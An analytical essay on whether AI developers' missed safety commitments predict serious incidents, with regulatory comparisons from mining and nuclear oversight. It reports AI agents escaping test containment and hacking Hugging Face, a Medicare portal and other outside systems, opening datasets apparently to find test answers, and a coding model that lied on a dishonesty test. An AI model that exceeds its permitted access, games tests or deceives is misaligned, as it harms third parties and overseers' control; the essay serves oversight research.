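In the framework it published in August 2025, xAI made an unusually precise commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time.

xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. There is some sense in that, since programmers mostly judge code by whether it works. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models increasingly do. A coding model that falsely reports that it has run a safety test could do more damage than a chatbot that lies about a film.

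This case is harder to dismiss as a paperwork problem than a late report is. xAI itself had chosen the test and the limit to identify models too dangerous to deploy, and the score was far beyond that limit. The exemption is also less convincing because xAI had not written it into the framework a week earlier.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. That release complied with the rule, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51% of the time. An overseer who recorded only whether each model passed would treat those two models as opposites, and would treat scores of 51% and 71.9% as the same.

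### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A company can also avoid missing a commitment by withdrawing it. Until February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that implied promise and turned some demanding future measures, such as security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

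Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave as a second reason that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could trigger a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

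The change worried Williams and Freund at first, but they came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models, as well as a roadmap of safety goals against which it would publicly grade itself. They also point out that the promise to pause had never been absolute, because a footnote in the second version of the RSP allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

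Critics object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firm. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls that Anthropic employees almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The change also fits a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

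Barkett and colleagues proposed a timing test that treats revisions after competitive events as normalization rather than learning, but the test is difficult to apply to version 3.0. Anthropic openly gave competition as its main reason for the revision, although it also said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals continued. Karnofsky's point about pressure, however, is a lesson from using the old policy.

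A count of missed commitments would not include any of this, because Anthropic broke no rule by changing its policy. It would also leave out smaller revisions, such as the one in May 2025 that excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of the company's security standards had to withstand. Anthropic called that change minor. The company also revised the RSP four times between the release of version 3.0 and 8 July 2026. An overseer has to work out which version applied at the time before deciding whether the company missed a commitment.

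### The Claude Mythos case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* soon argued that the company had probably broken its own policy.

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also required a shorter discussion of a new model between reports in two cases. When Anthropic "publicly deployed" a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the report's analysis. If it determined that a model used only by its own staff posed significant risks beyond those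 of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic makes an early version of Mythos available to its staff |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some outside partners start using Mythos |
| 25 March | The 30-day limit expires, if Anthropic judged the model risky enough on 24 February |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and publishes the discussion of its risks |

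Anthropic disclosed the early access itself. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which discusses the risks from misalignment, mentions an earlier release to "a small set of external customers". In the announcement, the company said many partners had been using the model for several weeks. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations received access.

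Whether the discussion was late depends on what "publicly deployed" means, and the policy did not define it. The post favours a broad reading, in which the term covers any deployment outside Anthropic. The launch partners run so much of the world's computing that a misaligned model could do enormous damage from inside their systems, so it would be strange to exempt them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos gives this reading some support. Anthropic quoted the duty that applies to public deployments when explaining its decisions about the model, and confirmed that Mythos was significantly more capable than its predecessors. If giving access to 40 more organizations counted as public deployment, it's hard to see why giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies did not.

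On the narrow reading, a model is publicly deployed only when the general public can use it. One person who replied to the post found this reading more natural. He suggested that Anthropic had copied the paragraph in the system card from an earlier card, or had written it while still planning a general release. The narrow reading is also supported by a footnote in the same card, where Anthropic wrote of Mythos that "the model has not been released". If this reading is correct, the rule did not require Anthropic to publish the discussion, so the discussion could not have been late.

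Under the narrow reading, the policy would oddly have rules for models that only Anthropic's staff can use and for models that anyone can use, but none for a model that dozens of outside organizations can use. Another person complained in a reply that Anthropic repeatedly implies it will do something and then, when people notice that it hasn't, says it never technically promised to.

Whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule is even less clear. The clock starts when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant extra risk, but the policy set no deadline for making that determination. Anthropic eventually judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was significant. The post includes an analysis by Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, that found a strong case for a violation, but the post's own conclusion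 is that the matter is unclear.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The post concedes that these details hardly affect the risk of catastrophe by themselves, and argues that they matter only if they show that Anthropic is bad at writing a checklist and following it. A future checklist might require the company to shut down a dangerous project. Some people also hope to have AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe, with a few humans supervising. Those humans would be under at least as much time pressure and would have to make much harder judgments than whether a release counts as public. The post concludes that getting "the easy stuff right" predicts getting the hard stuff right.

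This is the common-cause theory applied to a single company. It's plausible if the same overworked people, or the same habits, affect both publication dates and safety decisions. Anthropic did have wider problems at the time. In the risk update, it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of rigor would be "insufficient for more capable future models". In the system card, it added that discovering some oversights late had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

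According to the same documents, however, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos widely, to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done this for an earlier model. Anthropic may have been late with a document, but it improved a harder check that bore directly on the danger. And if the narrow reading is right, the fault was in how Anthropic wrote its rule, not in how it followed it. Vague rules might also predict trouble, but that wouldn't show that procedural lapses do.

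Doubt about whether a lapse occurred also weakens any evidence it provides about future failure. In the hypothetical industry of 1,000 operators, one with a lapse has a 3.9% chance of failing and one without has a 1.2% chance. An overseer who thinks a lapse is as likely as not should estimate the chance of failure at the midpoint, about 2.5%, which is only slightly above the 2% that applied before anyone looked for lapses.

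An overseer could judge Anthropic's readiness for more capable models better from the contents of the risk update than from its date, because the update included the company's own statement that its rigor would not be enough. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the part of the policy that covers such updates on individual models.

### Are the critics chasing details?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued against this kind of criticism when the British lawmakers accused Google. He thought most of the risk comes from models that companies use internally, so the public release date is a poor deadline for a report. Google had promised to report on its models' capabilities without saying when, so a late report did not necessarily break that promise. He also considered Meta and xAI far worse at publishing test results.

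Others replied that people naturally expect a promised report on a model by the time the model is released, and that a company that wants an extra month can say so in advance. Their main complaint was that the delay suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release, and that Google had given the UK AI Security Institute no access until afterwards. Stein-Perlman then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but said he might just not care much about them.

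A strict deadline can also make safety work worse. One participant in the exchange preferred to give companies a month after release, because a deadline on release day would lead them to rush their evaluations. Anthropic gave the same reason for lengthening its testing interval in 2024. This is a good reason to delay a report, but not to delay testing, which can prevent harm only if the company does it before people start using the model.

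Stein-Perlman's objection is strongest where a company, at worst, published something late. In several of the disputes, the critics allege more than lateness.

| Case | If the company is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | No lapse | Anthropic published a discussion of risks several weeks late |
| Deep Think | Google had evaluated the model adequately | Google released a new model on the strength of tests of an older one |
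| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI followed its framework in substance | OpenAI did not carry out or publish a promised assessment of loss of control |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The safeguards were not required | A model with strong hacking abilities lacked required safeguards |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | The limit did not cover coding models | xAI released a model that its own rule classed as too dishonest to deploy |

The Codex and Grok allegations, if true, are close to substantive violations because they concern whether a model was safe enough to release. An overseer would have reason to pursue them even if late reports did not predict serious failures. Counting them together with the Mythos dispute as broken promises would repeat the mistake of a trucking score that mixes reckless driving with expired certificates.

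## Did missed commitments come before serious AI incidents?

If missed commitments are a warning sign, we would expect companies to miss them before serious incidents, and the companies that miss the most to have the most incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are obvious companies to check. But with only four companies, a loose definition of "serious" could produce almost any pattern, so the term has to be defined before the cases are examined.

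Here an incident counts as serious if a company's model got into an outside organization's private computer systems without permission, or directly harmed a large number of people. The main facts must be undisputed. The date is when the incident happened, not when the public heard about it.

This rule excludes some things that many people would call serious, such as offensive posts by a chatbot. It excludes the reported use of Claude Mythos by people whom Anthropic had not authorized, because the failure was in controlling who could use the model, not what the model did. It also excludes the suicides and violent crimes that lawsuits blame partly on ChatGPT, since those claims are still allegations, though leaving them out favours OpenAI.

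### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack when the AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a test. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

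OpenAI's staff had seen early warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to, but OpenAI's teams did not raise the alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff investigated before deciding that the test did not need to stop. In its technical report on the attack, quoted by Axios, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

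KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Accounts differ on how OpenAI made the connection. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI worked out its role only after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. In his version, OpenAI investigated internally, contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face stopped the attack first in both accounts, but in Willison's OpenAI had at least noticed something by itself, which matters for judging its monitoring.

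Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. It also promised to isolate risky projects, restrict network access during tests and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop.

The decisions in May and June differed in kind from a procedural lapse such as a late report. The agents had already escaped by then, so the team in May was seeing a small version of the later failure. Letting the test continue also left a known danger in place.

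### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, reports that OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The Australian government may have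 been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

How much of the 84 days counts as late reporting depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. If staff knew in June, the company withheld the news for most of the summer. If they found the breach only while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face attack, most of the delay was a failure of monitoring. Either way, the late notice came after both the breach and the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have predicted either. The breach itself could have been a useful warning in June, but only if someone knew about it then.

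### Claude and Grok

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. A week later it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. In September Anthropic announced a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Its first review had missed that case, according to *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (TECH+, 2026, in Japanese).

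Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three cases to a misconfigured test environment at an outside contractor. The company blamed its operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, where it reports a model's tests and risks. The paperwork was complete, so an overseer who checked only whether Anthropic had published its system cards would have missed the warning in them.

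Anthropic also mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The comparison excludes this episode because the institute ran the test and had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic does not say that the model got into anyone's private systems.

xAI's failures involved its public chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without going through the required review. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologized. Neither episode meets the rule for a serious incident, but around the turn of 2026 Grok produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children, at users' request. That does meet it. xAI restricted the feature after regulators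 in several countries objected.

The May 2025 episode is a rare case of a company tracing its own public failure to a skipped procedure. It resembles the missing removal record at Boeing because the skipped review was meant to catch that kind of change. But the review was skipped as part of the same event as the failure, so nobody outside xAI could have used the lapse to predict the failure.

### What California alleges

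On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", which means it has reason to think they are true but has not proved them.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the introduction to the complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI's own account of events in late May and on 27 June supports part of this. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections while experimenting with models it knew were dangerous, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

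The allegation closest to a missed commitment is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which include its Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for.

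Bonta ties these failures to the attack in two ways. The first is a direct causal claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a weak environment with too little supervision. The monitoring allegation fits this claim well, since staff who were watching continuously might have ended the attack within hours. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on it, and in June a tool raised an alert that staff decided was no reason to stop.

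Bonta also claims in the legal complaint that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which is a form of the common-cause theory. Such a culture would explain why one company ignores warnings, leaves monitoring unfinished and is slow to report breaches. But this claim is much harder to prove, since almost any lapse at a fast-growing company could serve as evidence for it.

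The introduction lists no late or missing documents among the failures it places before the attack. Its complaints about paperwork concern what OpenAI did after the attack. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even if a court accepted all these claims, the case would show that a company with weak containment and unheeded alarms later had a breakout, but not that its late or missing publications predicted the attack.

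OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That statement does not address the allegation about monitoring.

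The point about other labs has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If every lab that runs such tests sometimes loses control of a model, the cause may lie more in the tests than in one company's habits. But Anthropic has disclosed nothing like an attack by 700 agents that lasted more than two days.

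### Four companies side by side

The table sets these incidents beside the main disputed and admitted lapses at the same four companies.

| Company | Date | Lapse, admitted or alleged | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without required safeguards | |
| OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | | A research model entered the Medicare portal |
| OpenAI | June–September 2026 | Published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI says it complied) | |
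| OpenAI | July 2026 | | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | 10 September 2026 | Told Australia about the June breach | |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Finished a round of tests three days late (admitted) | |
| Anthropic | March–April 2026 | Published its discussion of Claude Mythos's risks late, on one reading of its policy | |
| Anthropic | Disclosed July 2026 | | Claude models entered the systems of three organizations |
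| Anthropic | Disclosed September 2026 | | A fourth case of unauthorized access |
| Google | March–April 2025 | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report nearly a month after release | |
| Google | February 2026 | Released an updated Deep Think, allegedly without the required new evaluations | |
| Google | To date | | None disclosed |
| xAI | February–August 2025 | Published its full framework six months late | |
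| xAI | August 2025 | Released a coding model over its own limit on dishonesty (xAI says the limit did not apply) | |
| xAI | December 2025–January 2026 | | Grok produced sexualized images of real people |

At all three companies that had a serious incident, at least one lapse came first. Google also had lapses but has disclosed no incident. Every company in the table had a lapse, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and an overseer can't use the presence of a lapse to judge which companies are more likely to have a serious incident.

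The lapses and the incidents also mostly involve different dangers. xAI's limit on dishonesty has no obvious connection with sexual images, nor does the date on which Anthropic published a document about Mythos with a contractor's misconfigured test environment. The closest match is the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with strong hacking abilities. Five months later, other OpenAI models with such abilities attacked an outside company.

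Even so, the connection is loose. The February dispute was about safeguards for a publicly released product, while the attack came out of internal testing and was driven mainly by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and only a small number of staff used. Most of the commitments that watchdogs track concern public releases, so recorded lapses are little help in judging the part of the business where this attack began. Legal duties can have the same gap. The European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The developer of a model used only for research would therefore have no such duty to miss, however dangerous the research.

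### Openness, size and suspicion

A company's entries in both columns depend heavily on how much it reveals. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to California investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27, at most about a third of them. Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and it still missed one.

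If some companies disclose more than others, lapses and incidents can appear linked even when they are not. Suppose two companies each have ten lapses and ten incidents, and one discloses 80% of each while the other discloses 20%. The public record then shows eight lapses and eight incidents at the first company and two of each at the second. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that companies with more lapses have more incidents, and that the more open company is four times as dangerous.

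Google's empty cell is just as hard to interpret. Google may have had no serious incidents, or it may have had some that never became public. If it had two, and each had a one-in-three chance of becoming public, there would be a 44% chance that both stayed private. Incidents that hurt an outsider are more likely to become public because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did. But Services Australia did not hear from OpenAI for 84 days.

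Exposure distorts this comparison too, as it did for mines and trucks. If OpenAI had lost control 80 times in a million test runs, and Anthropic four times in 10,000, Anthropic's rate would be five times as high. These run counts are invented, but without the real ones, comparing 80 with four is meaningless. The two companies may also define an incident differently.

An incident also gives watchdogs a reason to look for lapses at a company they already distrust. Days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have met OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If they were right, OpenAI had missed a commitment before the attack by using such a model without the strongest safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions about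 this. But the critics inferred the lapse from the attack. If another company had a model with the same abilities but its tests had stayed contained, the model would not have attracted this scrutiny, and the table would show no lapse for that company.

Some lapses came too late to count as warnings. OpenAI's notice to Australia, its missing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra and its alleged failure to answer subpoenas all followed the Hugging Face attack. Incidents can also lead to lapses by prompting new commitments that a company can then miss. OpenAI has now promised to alert staff within 30 minutes, which a company that never had such an attack may not have done.

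### How the answer changes with the definition

The likelihood ratio is 1 under the broadest definition of a lapse. Under stricter definitions it is above or below 1, depending on which part of the definition the overseer tightens.

| What counts as a lapse | Companies with one before a serious incident, or with one and no incident | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any missed or disputed commitment | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | 1 |
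| Releasing a model without required tests or safeguards, if the critics are right | OpenAI, Google, xAI | 0.67 |
| Clearly missing a deadline that the company had set itself | Anthropic, xAI | No upper limit |
| Any of these releases, if the companies are right | None | Undefined |

In the second row, two of the three companies with incidents had a lapse, but so did Google, the only company without an incident, so a lapse would be a slight sign of safety. In the third row, two of the three had a lapse and Google had none, so every company that missed a deadline also had an incident. (Google's Gemini report doesn't count here because it had no promised date.) This is very weak evidence that missed deadlines predict incidents, because if two of the four companies had been picked at random, there would have been a 50% chance that both had incidents. OpenAI, which had the largest attack, also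 had no lapse under this definition.

The figures also depend on what counts as a serious incident. If the Hitler posts of July 2025 counted, xAI's first serious incident would come before it released the coding model that broke its dishonesty limit, so that lapse would no longer be a warning. If only an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack counted, OpenAI would be the only company to have had a serious incident, and one company's history can't establish a correlation.

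The record does show, more narrowly, that small escapes at OpenAI came before the large one. This fits Hopkins's advice to measure events as close to the accident as possible, but it doesn't show how likely a small escape is to turn into a large one. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and most of those escapes evidently did not become anything like the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company knows how many alerts like the one on 27 June its staff dismissed correctly.

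### What a real test would need

Four companies are too few to compare, but each of them runs many tests, so a researcher could compare individual test runs instead. The researcher would check whether staff skipped a required step, such as checking the test environment or reviewing earlier alerts, more often before runs that ended in a loss of control than before other runs. Comparing runs within one company would also remove most of the differences in openness and reputation.

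Such a study could be fairly small. Suppose staff had skipped a step before 60% of the runs that went wrong and 30% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2. About 42 runs of each kind would give a researcher an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's 80 or more incidents might already be enough if they were reasonably independent. If many of them came from one faulty environment or one training run, they would provide much less evidence.

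METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has suggested what independent investigators should establish after an incident. According to The Decoder, its list includes which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The facts on its list are the right ones to collect, but investigators would also need them for a sample of runs without incidents. Otherwise, like accident reports, the investigations would cover only cases that went wrong and couldn't show whether the same conditions were just as common when nothing happened.

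To compare companies, a regulator would need a list of every commitment each company made, met or missed, with its due date. It would also need the number of agent runs and a shared definition of an incident. Someone would have to judge each lapse without knowing whether an incident followed, because an attack can change how people read a rule, as the dispute over the "critical" threshold shows. The people looking for lapses would also have to search Google's record as thoroughly as OpenAI's.

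Much of this information probably exists in the companies' logs. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding part of it, the details of "the full universe of incidents". If the court orders OpenAI to hand over those details, researchers could start with them, but they would still need records of uneventful runs for comparison.

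## Should overseers act on paperwork lapses?

An overseer has to decide what to do about a late report before anyone knows whether it is a sign of a serious problem. Most operators that file late would never have had a serious failure, so most follow-ups will prove unnecessary. Following up can still be worthwhile if a failure would do enough harm.

### When a follow-up pays for itself

Whether to follow up on a lapse depends on four numbers: the cost of following up (c), the probability that the operator will have a serious failure without a follow-up (p), the share of such failures that a follow-up would prevent (r) and the cost of a failure (H). On average a follow-up saves p × r × H, so it is worth making when this is more than c.

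In the hypothetical industry of 1,000 operators, 3.9% of those with a lapse fail, compared with 1.2% of those without one. Suppose the follow-up is an inspection that prevents a quarter of failures. The overseer would have to inspect about 102 operators with a lapse, or about 347 without a lapse, to prevent one failure.

| Cost of a failure | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 102 times the cost of an inspection | Inspect nobody |
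| Between 102 and 347 times | Inspect only operators with a lapse |
| More than 347 times | Inspect everyone |

The lapse changes the decision only in the middle row. If an inspection costs $10,000, that row covers failures costing between about $1 million and $3.5 million. An explosion at a refinery can cost far more, in which case the overseer should inspect every refinery, including those that file their paperwork on time. The range is narrower when lapses predict failures less strongly. In the earlier example where bad management was the only link between lapses and failures, it would cover failures costing 171 to 215 times as much as an inspection.

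Lapses are more useful to an overseer who can't inspect everyone. An overseer limited to 100 inspections a year would prevent an average of half a failure a year by choosing operators at random, and about one by choosing among those with a lapse. This advantage doesn't depend on what a failure costs. Most regulators are probably closer to this situation than to the one in the table.

The easiest number to forget is r. Even a perfect warning is useless if nobody can do anything about the danger. The record of two American regulators suggests that this problem is common.

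### Mines with a pattern of violations

In 1977 Congress gave the US mine regulator, MSHA, a special power over mines that keep breaking the rules. Once MSHA has notified a mine that it has a "pattern of violations", if inspectors find a new significant and substantial violation within 90 days, MSHA orders miners out of the affected area until the mine fixes the problem.

MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) describes two ways a mine can qualify as having a pattern of violations. The first requires at least 50 significant and substantial citations in 12 months, either a high citation rate or high negligence, frequent use of MSHA's stronger enforcement orders, and worse injuries than similar mines. The second requires 100 such citations and 40 of the stronger citations and orders. Missing paperwork doesn't count unless it is part of a violation likely to cause serious harm.

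The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes a 1980 draft rule in which MSHA listed ten factors for identifying problem mines, including the number of violations concerning reports, plans, examinations and training. MSHA withdrew the draft in 1985 after commenters objected that it was complex, statistical and vague.

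MSHA took nearly 13 years to finish its rules and then put no mine on notice for almost 17 years. It issued its first notice in 2008 but did not enforce it, because a review commission had changed some of the citations behind it. Before the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, MSHA had plenty of evidence about the mine but no working way to act on it. A computer error had kept the mine off MSHA's latest list of potential offenders. According to a newspaper report quoted in ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk*, the mine's owner had also contested most of its serious citations, and MSHA could not count a citation while a challenge was pending.

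After the explosion MSHA began to use the power more seriously, and in 2013 it simplified the rules. The Department of Labor reports that significant and substantial violations later fell by 66% at the mines that went through the process, and that lost-time injuries fell by 55%. This is weak evidence that the process caused the improvements, because MSHA picks mines that have just had a terrible year, and many of them would improve anyway. In an earlier calculation of the same kind, the department compared inspections in the six months before MSHA acted with inspections afterwards, apparently without a comparison group. The mines also report their own injury figures.

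A better test would compare mines just above the threshold with mines just below it. A mine with 51 serious citations is probably much like one with 49, so if injuries fell faster at the mines just above the threshold, the notice would be the likely reason.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) imposed more than $1 billion in fines between 2000 and 2017 without evaluating whether they deterred unsafe operation, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019).

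### Graded findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades inspection findings by safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), its staff manual, links each grade to a response. A plant with only green findings gets routine inspections and corrects its own problems. A white finding usually brings an extra inspection, and a yellow one brings a broader one. After several yellow findings or one red, the NRC does its own assessment of the plant's safety culture. If it loses confidence that the operator can run the plant safely, it orders a shutdown.

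About 99% of the findings and other measures that feed into these assessments are green, so the NRC does little about most individual lapses, but it looks for patterns among them. Inspectors label a finding with the weakness that contributed most to it, such as poor human performance or a failure to find and fix problems. If enough findings share the same kind of label for long enough, the NRC declares a "cross-cutting issue" and presses the plant to deal with it.

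This regulatory procedure applies the common-cause theory. The NRC expanded it after the 2002 discovery of serious damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, which investigators traced to a weak safety culture. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* records both the hope that the changes would give earlier warning of decline and the objection from some in the industry that safety culture is too subjective to measure.

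*Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports what an NRC team found when it checked 15 years of data to see whether plants getting only routine oversight needed more the following year.

| Labelled findings in one year | Plants that needed more oversight the next year |
|---|---|
| Human performance: 14 or more | 42.4% |
| Human performance: fewer than 14 | 17.5% |
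| Finding and fixing problems: 6 or more | 43.2% |
| Finding and fixing problems: fewer than 6 | 17.0% |

The findings came before the decline, and the difference is large enough to be useful. But the outcome is the NRC's decision to increase oversight, not an accident, and an inspector who has found 14 faults at a plant has good reason to look harder the next year. The link was weaker with events that raised the risk of damage to the reactor core, whether or not the plant was to blame for them. All the findings were also more than minor, so they were more serious than most late forms.

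The signal would also miss most of the plants that got worse. McKenna describes the flagged plants as roughly the worst tenth. If so, nearly four in five of the plants that needed more oversight had not been flagged.

Even when the NRC spotted a weakness, it often failed to get the plant to act. A 2014 review found no correlation between having a formal cross-cutting issue and a plant's overall performance. That could be because warnings prompted some plants to improve, but others had the same issues for several assessments and did nothing meaningful about them. One plant needed the most intensive oversight short of a shutdown order after the NRC had used every option the programme offered without lasting improvement. In the decision rule, p was high and r was close to zero.

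In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a cross-cutting issue, and by the 2023 review no plant had reached it for human performance or for finding and fixing problems. The current manual requires at least 20 human-performance findings in 12 months, in three consecutive assessments, but McKenna's team found a much higher rate of decline at plants with only 14 in a single year. Green findings also fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them, which made a fixed threshold much harder to reach even at plants that hadn't improved.

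The NRC sends inspectors to plants without waiting for a pattern of lapses. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC still assumes that it will station at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor. American bank regulators similarly keep examiners at the largest banks. With very little effort, a resident can find out whether a record was late because a clerk was sick or because a pump was neglected. But residents may become too familiar with the site. In the medical-device study, repeat visits by the same investigator were less informative, which is a good argument for rotating residents.

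### Perfect paperwork

Once operators know that late reports attract inspectors, they have a reason to improve the reports instead of the work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

The damage this does depends on which operators respond. If every operator in the hypothetical industry hires a clerk who prevents half of its lapses, the likelihood ratio stays at 2, but only 6 of the 20 operators that fail have a lapse beforehand, instead of 12. If only the operators that are going to fail hire clerks, because they have the most to hide, lapses become equally common in both groups and no longer predict failure.

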